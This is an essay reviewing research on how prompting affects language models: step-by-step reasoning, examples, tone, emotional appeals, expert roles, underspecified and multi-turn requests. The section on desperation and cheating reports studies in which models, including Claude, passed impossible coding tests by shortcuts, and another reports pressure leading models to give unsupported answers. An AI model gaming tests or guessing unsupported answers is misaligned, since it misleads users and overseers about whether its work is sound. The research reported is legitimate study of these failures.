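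The low starting figure comes from a baseline prompt that ended with words like "The answer is", which encourage the model to give a number straight away. The experiment therefore compares step-by-step working with an immediate answer, and doesn't show what the model would have done if left to reply as it liked. The wording of the request for an answer could also distort the scores. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with a plainer request, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. With the same change, accuracy on MultiArith still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%.

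That result is strong evidence of a latent capability. The phrase was the same for every question and contained no facts about any of them, so the arithmetic must have come from the model. Eight worked examples did better still, reaching 93.0%, so putting in more effort than typing a stock phrase could improve results further. Eight examples without the working reached only 33.8%.

### Where the working helps

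People soon recommended "think step by step" for every kind of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

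Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests, which covered 14 models and 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written working came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. They then separated planning (turning a problem into equations) from carrying out the plan. Written working helped mainly with carrying out the plan, but models did better still when they wrote the plan and handed it to a conventional program to solve.

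This fits the explanation in terms of serial steps. One commonsense question they mention is where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, takes a single connection with no intermediate result to write down, so writing at length doesn't make the question easier. Kojima and colleagues had seen the same thing on CommonsenseQA, where the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

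Even the small gain outside mathematics may overstate the method's benefit. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give direct answers as much computation, for instance by letting the model answer several times and combining the results.

### What examples tell the model

Few-shot examples don't need to include any working. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "The parcel came early: praise" and "Nobody answered the phone: complaint", followed by "The lid was cracked:". From the two examples, a model can infer that the text is a customer's remark, that the task is to classify the remark rather than reply to it, and that the answer is one word, either "praise" or "complaint".

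A model may learn surprisingly little from worked examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a complaint might be labelled as praise. Accuracy fell only slightly. The examples helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. This fits the idea that examples work by selecting a task. Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples teach the model nothing new, a view summarised in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026).

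Kojima and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model examples from the wrong subject. Multiple-choice commonsense questions with written working raised its accuracy on multiple-choice algebra from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from algebra examples. On MultiArith, where the answers are plain numbers, the model scored only 27.0% with the same commonsense examples, compared with 88.2% with matching ones.

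An unfamiliar task is different because the model has to learn the rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used fruit words as the points of a graph and asked models to predict the word two steps to the right. To prevent written reasoning, the experimenters turned it off or down to "low" and limited answers to 16 tokens. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time. Current models can therefore still gain a lot from examples, at least when the task is unfamiliar and they can't write out their reasoning. But part of that gain comes from information the user supplies, so it isn't purely elicitation.

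In older models, reordering the same examples could take a model from nearly the best known score to guessing, as Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-3's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the order. As with formatting, a good order for one model didn't carry over to another.

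The order of examples now seems to matter much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models with up to 27 billion weights and on GPT-5-nano. The standard deviation between orders was about 2 points, which implies a gap of around 6 points between the best and worst of ten. Changing the examples made only slightly more difference than reordering them. The order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

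### How the gain moved into the model

Developers responded to these results by putting worked solutions into the training data. The effect shows up when later models are given the same phrase on the same benchmark, GSM8K. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 this way in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, and the table compares their results with those of Kojima and colleagues.

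| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |

The phrase raised scores by 30 points in 2022, but by only 14 with Llama and about 2 with Qwen and with Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics. The 2022 figure is inflated because its baseline required an immediate answer, while the later baseline let the models write freely. But that freedom was enough for the later models because training had taught them to show their working. Qwen and Mathstral did better with only the question than text-davinci-002 did with any of these prompts.

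On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, Mathstral worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 15 liters. Llama began with "16 liters", got 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. It could do the sums but gave an answer too early, and the step-by-step instruction helps by delaying the answer.

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower when given worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style distracts the model from the problem. The loss nearly disappeared when Mathstral had written the examples itself, which supports this explanation. Some other apparent effects came from the scoring method. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the software looked for an answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when the model was asked to restate its final number, although the solutions were identical.

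The most elaborate prompting of the period was probably Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4 in 2023. For each medical exam question, software searched a database for similar solved questions and put them in the prompt, along with explanations that GPT-4 had written. The model then answered several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software took the most common answer as final. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% on the MedQA question set.

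A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave the same questions to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with a plain prompt. It scored 96.0% and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Memorised questions probably don't explain the result, since o1-preview also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Still, a user with no prompting technique could beat an expert team's best prompt for the older model by using the newer one. Medprompt kept its lead on one of the other tests, MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

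Techniques that had helped GPT-4 gave mixed results with o1-preview. Including five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and examples slightly hurt performance on average across all the benchmarks. A more detailed description of the task helped a little. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped on every benchmark, but software can do that without any skill from the user.

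Wharton's Prompting Science Report 2, published in June 2025, examined step-by-step requests in both ordinary and reasoning models. According to the summary on Wharton's *Research and Insights* page, ordinary models improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable. For someone who asks only once, the variability partly offsets the gain. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. They were already writing a chain of thought, so the request mostly led them to write more of the same.

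Tests of adding examples to a prompt show a similar pattern. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores at classifying text by 1% to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. In *TEMPER* (2026), open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight worked examples and 80.9% when simply asked to reason. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when *Absurd World* (2026) added examples, though a perfect score could not have improved. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that also read images and found that asking for a chain of thought lowered every model's scores. Most of these models are small or old, and there is little evidence on the strongest current systems.

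Developers' advice changed along with the models. When o1 came out, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI recommended simple, direct prompts and warned that examples might not improve performance and could hinder it. For later models in the series, The Decoder quotes OpenAI as recommending high-level guidance and telling users to avoid "think step by step". OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* likewise says that reasoning models and ordinary GPT models need different prompts. The models it names, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, are now well behind OpenAI's best, so the details may be out of date. Users no longer have to ask reasoning models to reason step by step, whether training gave the models that ability or only brought out what was already there.

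### Effort settings

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, typically low, medium or high, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Changing the setting doesn't change the model's weights or the question. A higher setting usually produces a longer chain of thought, which makes the answer slower and more expensive.

More reasoning effort doesn't always give a better answer. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings on questions that required arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference. Accuracy on questions about real facts was 90.75% at low effort, 94.25% at medium and 92.67% at high. The pattern was the same when the facts were invented, and the confidence intervals for the changes excluded zero. The test covered one fairly small model on one kind of task, so medium may not be the best setting elsewhere. Choosing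 the right model mattered more in the same study. The reasoning version of another open model, OLMo-3-7B, beat the ordinary version by 15 points on the questions about real facts.

A prompt's wording can also affect how long a model reasons. Nori and colleagues told o1-preview in one prompt that there was an emergency and speed was vital, and in another that it should take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens and higher accuracy. It also said that the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the emotional appeal. If the gain came from longer reasoning, users can now get it by choosing a menu setting, without special wording.

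Choosing an effort level well takes some judgement, since the user has to guess how hard the task is and decide how long to wait for an answer. It is a skill in using the product, but I wouldn't count it as prompting skill, because it doesn't depend on what the user writes and anyone can copy it by choosing the same option. An experiment that compares skilled and unskilled users should therefore fix the effort level for everyone. Otherwise researchers may credit the skilled users' prompts with a gain that came from the effort level.

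## Politeness, threats, emotional appeals and expert roles

A user can also change the manner of a request without changing its content. People thank the model, insult it, offer it money, tell it that their career depends on the answer, or tell it that it is a professor of physics. These devices might work because, in the training text, the way someone asks a question tends to go with the kind of answer that follows. A courteous question on a forum may get a more careful reply than an insult, and physicists write better answers about physics than laypeople do. A prompt that resembles the start of a good exchange should therefore make a good answer more likely. If so, the prompt selects a behaviour the model already has.

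The argument is better at explaining why tone might change an answer's style than why it might change which option the model picks in an exam. It also gives no firm prediction of whether a given tone will help or hurt, so almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. For example, an insult could lead to a sullen reply, as on a forum, or to a quick and exact one, as from a nervous employee.

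The best-known early attempt to improve responses with emotional appeals is EmotionPrompt (2023). Li, Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to requests, according to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). In the title of their paper, Li, Wang and colleagues claimed that emotional stimuli can enhance language models. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They found that impolite prompts often did worse, very polite ones weren't reliably better, and the best level of politeness differed between languages.

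*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) quotes another study's figures for GPT-4, which don't suggest that politeness has a steady effect. On a scale from 1 (rudest) to 8 (politest), accuracy was 76.5% at level 1 and 75.8% at level 8. The lowest score, 73.9%, came at level 3 and the highest, 79.1%, at level 4. If politeness itself were responsible, the worst and best results would hardly be at adjacent levels. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B, made more mistakes with the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag.

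### Four points on fifty questions

Dobariya and Kumar, at Pennsylvania State University, then found the opposite. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, along with the answers. Each question had five versions, ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, and they ran every version ten times. It scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. Fortune covered the result under the headline *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, although the article mentioned that the sample was small and the study had not been peer reviewed.

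On a 50-question test, a difference of four percentage points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference, but they calculated it from the variation between ten runs of the same 50 questions. That variation shows how much the model's answers to those questions change by chance. It doesn't show how the insult would affect answers to other questions, because repeating 50 questions ten times doesn't test the model on 500 different ones.

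To generalise the result to other questions, we have to treat the 50 questions as the sample. Suppose the insult turned two wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else. If tone had no general tendency to help, each change would be as likely to hurt as to help, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time. More realistically, the tone might change the verdict on five of the 50 questions, some for the better and some for the worse. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4.4 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take around 250 questions. The experiment supports little beyond the claim that these prefixes shifted GPT-4o's score on these 50 questions.

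The same researchers repeated the test in February 2026 and reported the results in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). The table compares these results with the original ones.

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 paper | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
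| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4 points in the 2025 paper to 0.4 in the rerun. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the 2025 paper (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in the rerun (p = 0.023). Two significant results in opposite directions are a good reason to distrust a test that counts only the variation between runs. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, but in that case the first result was not a lasting rule about how to address the model.

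### Larger tests of tone

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the Penn State prefixes on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. They compared very polite, neutral and very rude versions, which gave 54 differences in accuracy. Four were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. In three of the four, neutral prompts did better than very rude ones, by 2 to 3 points in philosophy or law. In the other, neutral prompts did better than very polite ones. Most of the remaining differences also leaned slightly against rudeness. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, every difference was below 2 points.

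Dobariya and Kumar's 2026 paper added 570 questions from MMLU and two more extreme tones, flattery and threats. Two of its four models appeared very sensitive to tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% with a polite prefix and 60.5% with a flattering one, and GPT-5-nano's score fell from 82.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a threat. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) put the same questions to the same models with an instruction to write out their reasoning. All figures in the table are percentage points.

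| Model | Spread over seven tones, first test | Spread over seven tones, reasoning written out | Threat minus neutral, first test | Threat minus neutral, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The large effects disappeared, and in three of the four models the effect of a threat changed sign. The best tone changed for every model. If tone changes whether the answer is correct on a tenth of the questions, the standard error with 570 questions is about 1.3 points, so most of the remaining differences could come from the choice of questions. The researchers had also rewritten the prefixes between the two tests and turned off Gemini's hidden reasoning, so the comparison isn't clean. But the instruction to reason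 seems to have raised scores far more than any choice of tone. With a neutral prefix, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score rose from 70.9% to 88.3%.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between "reasoning modes". A threat would make Gemini 2.5 Flash put more effort into reasoning, but make GPT-5-nano divert effort to checking for policy violations. They call the idea speculative, and its weakness is that it assigns a new mode to each result after the fact. Some of the lost points may instead be scoring errors. If a model responds to the abuse before it answers, it won't return only a letter, and the scoring software may fail to read the answer.

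### First-person emotion

EmotionPrompt put pressure on the model, but users also say how they feel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*. They had GPT-4o write short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", and placed one before an otherwise unchanged question. They tested three main models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) on six benchmarks, always at temperature zero.

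In most cases, accuracy hardly changed. On GSM8K, DeepSeek scored 95.0% with no emotion added to the prompt and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. The largest loss from a prefixed emotion was 1.8 points, for anger with GPT-OSS, an extra model in that test. Rewriting the whole question lowered accuracy far more. Rewrites that expressed surprise lowered the scores of GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen by more than 7 points each, perhaps because some of the rewrites obscured the problem.

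Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the emotions being mild or on the sentences being written by a model. On medical exam questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am very angry" or "I am extremely angry" made little further difference. In case the model's sentences sounded insincere, four graduate students wrote their own for 250 questions. On the 219 questions with a usable answer key, the human sentences gave much the same results. Effects varied most on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning where the user's mood could plausibly be relevant, but no emotion was consistently best there either.

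An average near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others, as happened with "please" and "I order you". Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with a method called EmotionRL, which picks an emotion for each question. For every training question they ran the model with all six emotions and recorded r_k, which is 1 if the answer with emotion k was right and 0 if it was wrong. They turned these results into target weights:

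w_k = exp((r_k − r̄)/τ) / Σ_j exp((r_j − r̄)/τ)

Here r̄ is the average of the six results, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour success. If only fear and sadness led to the right answer, each gets a weight of 0.29 and each of the other emotions gets 0.11. If all six succeed or all six fail, the weights are equal and the question provides no information about which emotion works best. A small network then learns to predict the weights from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, the network chooses the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once.

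On the five benchmarks with suitable training data, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions. The test questions were separate from the training questions, so the result doesn't come just from picking whichever emotion happened to score best. However, the average of six mostly useless prefixes is easy to beat. The comparison also doesn't show that the emotional content is what helps. Sadrieh's results suggested that ordinary rephrasings suit some questions and not others, so a selector choosing among six neutral sentences might do as well. A person couldn't practise this as a skill, because training the selector takes thousands of questions with known answers.

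### Expert roles

Assigning the model an expert role, such as "You are a world-class physicist", is the technique model developers have recommended most often. The reasoning is that experts' writing contains more correct answers, so a model imitating an expert should be right more often.

Wharton's Prompting Science Report 4 tested this on six models. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers used nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary for managers, says each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt. That makes roughly 12,500 answers for each model and prompt combination, far more than in the Penn State experiments.

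Expert roles gave no consistent improvement over a prompt with no role. Matching the role to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the older models still tested, which improved with expert roles. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

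Unhelpful roles had clearer effects. Telling the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, and the effect of a layperson role varied from model to model. This difference between expert and unhelpful roles fits the idea of selection quite well. A model can imitate someone who knows less than it does by withholding or distorting what it knows, but an expert role can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Fine-tuning has also already taught these models to aim for the correct answer, which leaves little for the word "expert" to select.

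A mismatched role, such as an expert in another field, sometimes lowered scores too, partly because of refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined to answer, saying it lacked the expertise, in some cases on more than 10 of the 25 attempts, although it could answer without the role. A benchmark that counts refusals as errors will record this as a loss of accuracy, but the model is playing the role it was given and hasn't become worse at the subject.

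Roles do change how an answer reads. Wharton gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, who would flag different risks and opportunities in the same plan. That may be what the user wants for open-ended work. Such a role tells the model which considerations to cover, so it is more like giving an instruction than unlocking an ability.

### Length, hedging and honesty

Tone affected the length of the models' responses more than their accuracy. In the step-by-step experiment, GPT-4o averaged 291 tokens after flattery and 223 after a rude command. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prefix and 44% fewer, 1,222, with the neutral one. Developers usually pay for each token a model writes, so longer responses cost more. Kumar and Dobariya kept the prefixes to similar lengths so that the input wouldn't explain the difference, but the prefixes also gave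 different instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", while the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, so some of the apparent effect of rudeness came from the instruction to be brief.

Praise can change how cautiously a model writes. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B mathematics problems with prompts that praised either hedging when uncertain or confident, concise answers. With 24 runs in each condition, the model hedged in 3 or 4 runs when the prompt praised caution and in 1 when it praised confidence. Accuracy at medium reasoning effort was 62.5% with both prompts. At high effort, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence, a difference of only three runs.

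People often work harder for pay, and *Artificial Effort* (2026) includes an experimental design based on the possibility that models have picked up the same tendency from human-written text. But rewards can also lead models to give unsupported answers. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models fill in details about people, such as their occupation, from texts that sometimes didn't contain the information, in which case the right response was that the answer couldn't be determined. With ordinary instructions, the models gave an unsupported occupation 17.0% of the time. Offering to pay for every answer other than "cannot determine" raised this to 29.3%, and threatening to remove the model from the job for low accuracy raised it to 25.7%.

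The payment offer's effect isn't surprising, because the offer implied that the user preferred a guess. The threat is more worrying because it was meant to make the models accurate, but it made them more likely to give an answer the text didn't justify. Under such threats, GPT-5.6 Luna abstained in 49.8% of cases, down from 67.7%. GPT-5.6 is much more recent than most of the models in the tone experiments, so pressure still affects honesty in at least some current systems. A plain reminder about namesakes worked better and eliminated the unsupported occupations, as did hiding the person's name. These effects wouldn't show up in an exam with no "don't know" option, because such an exam doesn't penalize guesses.

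### Desperation and cheating

The most striking evidence that emotion matters inside a model comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal representations of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion. Then they fed the stories back through the network, recorded the hidden states and averaged them. For an emotion e, the core of the calculation is

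v_e = h̄_e − h̄

where h̄_e is the average hidden state over the stories about e, and h̄ is the average over all the emotions. The difference, v_e, is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion in particular. The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When only the dose changes in a user's message about taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level. Sofroniew and colleagues say none of this implies that the model feels anything.

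The researchers then gave Claude coding tasks with impossible requirements, such as a time limit too short for summing a list of numbers. Claude could pass the tests only by cheating, for example with a shortcut that happened to work on the test cases. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. To find out whether the vector influenced cheating, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it.

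Steering changes the network's internal state directly and leaves the prompt alone, so it shows that the representation affects cheating, but not that a harsh prompt causes cheating or that a kind one prevents it. To have those effects, a prompt would have to change the same representation in the expected direction and by a large enough amount. The Tylenol example shows that prompts can change the activity of these vectors, but the direction isn't always what a well-meaning user would expect. When a user told Claude that it was the wisest AI ever and basically perfect, the fine-tuned model showed less "happy" and "jubilant" activity than the base model and more "uneasy" and "troubled" activity. Anthropic also describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the text at that point rather than a lasting mood, so a warm greeting may have little effect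 by the time the tests start to fail. In the coding example, "desperate" activity rose as the failures mounted, not in response to anything rude from the user.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, varied the prompt on impossible coding tasks, but used a tiny model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and ran each of eight framings only 20 times. The model's final answers contained words that suggest a shortcut in 11 of 20 runs under "pressure" and in none of the 20 under "calm". However, the pressure prompt said that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", and the scoring program counted "narrow shortcut" as a sign of cheating, so a model that merely repeated the user's words would have been scored as cheating. On a stricter measure, the model passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones in 3 of 20 runs under pressure and none under calm, a gap that chance would produce nearly a quarter of the time.

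The framings without explicit permission had much weaker effects. Shortcut words appeared in 3 of 20 runs with a claim that the system was down and users were suffering, in 2 of 20 with a threat to cancel the project, and in none with an attempt to shame the model. Usman concludes that permission to aim only at the visible tests was a stronger trigger than stress.

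## Information and instructions that only the user can supply

A model often gives a disappointing answer because the user left something out and the model filled the gap with a default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this *underspecification*. The prompt omits essential requirements, so several conflicting answers are valid.

Suppose a shop owner pastes in the list below and writes, "Clean up my customer list and write the dates out in full."

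| Name | Phone | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 555 0101 | 03/04/2025 |
| Ana Ruiz | 555 0199 | 07/06/2025 |
| Ben Okoro | | 05/02/2025 |

The two entries for Ana may come from one person who registered twice or from two people with the same name, so the model could keep the earlier entry, the later one or both. It could keep or delete Ben's incomplete entry, and it could read 03/04/2025 as 3 April or 4 March. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible lists, and a competent assistant might return any of them, though the owner wants a particular one.

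| Sentence added to the request | Reasonable lists left |
|---|---|
| (none) | 12 |
| If a name appears twice, keep only the latest entry. | 4 |
| Keep customers who have no phone number. | 2 |
| The dates are written day first. | 1 |

Each sentence rules out lists that were reasonable but wrong for this shop. If the model's default matched the owner's wishes 70% of the time on each point, independently, it would get all three right only 34% of the time. Stating one requirement would raise that to 49%, and stating two to 70%.

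The extra sentences tell the model which of the twelve lists the owner wants. They don't uncover a hidden ability, because the model could have produced any of the lists from the start. Some of that information needn't come from the owner. If one of the dates had been 23/04/2025, the model could have worked out that the day comes before the month. But nothing in the list shows whether this shop keeps entries for customers without phone numbers.

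### How well models guess

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. They then used automated checks to measure how often answers from GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o3-mini met each requirement.

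Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, than requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

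The models also met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues had taken from developers' existing prompts, even when the prompt left them out. Developers therefore often ask for things the model would have done anyway, while leaving other requirements unstated.

A model that correctly guesses what a user left unstated may stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which a model met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A user who had never needed to ask for skimmable answers would then have seemed worse at prompting.

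Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models missed others for no obvious reason. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state improved results by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. These models are old now, and stronger ones may follow longer lists and guess unstated requirements better, but they can't work out what a particular shop owner prefers when the prompt holds no clue.

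### The same request in pieces

A user can also spread all the information a model needs over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of their school problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

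The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: writing code, database queries, commands for other software, solutions to mathematics problems, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each main condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They also tested two ways of repeating the pieces, using two models and the first four tasks. The table gives the average scores out of 100 on those four tasks.

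| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a bulleted list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The bulleted list shows that cutting up and rewording the instruction did little damage. Across all 15 models, the score with the list was 95.1% of the original score, while the score with the pieces in separate messages was about 61% of it. The 39% fall that people usually quote is therefore relative to the original score, not a fall of 39 percentage points. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that the scoring even favoured the conversations in pieces, because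 the model could answer after every message and received the score of its best attempt.

Laban and colleagues divided the fall into lost aptitude and lost reliability. For each instruction they took the scores S from the ten runs and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability rose by 112%.

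This division depends partly on how the tasks are scored. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six runs, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability is also 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. Even so, the models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, so in the terms used here, their performance fell much further than their capability.

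In the snowball problem, once the user has said that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, the model may answer "3 hours". Then the user mentions the melting, which reduces the rate to 12 an hour and makes the right answer 5 hours. By then the model's wrong answer is part of the prompt. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on what they had already written. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Among the tasks, translation was an exception because the model could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

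Simple technical fixes did little. With the temperature at zero, the gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points. Warning the model that the request would arrive in pieces improved results by about 1%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch reduces the loss significantly.

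Putting the pieces into one message adds no information, whereas the shop owner's extra sentences did. The improvement therefore comes from elicitation, and it is larger and more general than any gain from politeness or expert roles. The technique is also easy to copy. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, and to put all their requirements in the first message. A user can also ask the model to summarize the requirements, then paste that summary into the new conversation.

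Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on questions that real patients had asked in sequence. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are weaker evidence, since a follow-up is a new question and may be harder.

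### Instruction files and expert procedures

Programmers now give many of their instructions to coding agents, models whose harness lets them run commands and edit files. To avoid repeating themselves, they put standing instructions in a file, often named AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every task. More than 60,000 public code repositories have such a file. It usually describes the layout of the code, the tools to use and the project's conventions. Several agents can write one when asked.

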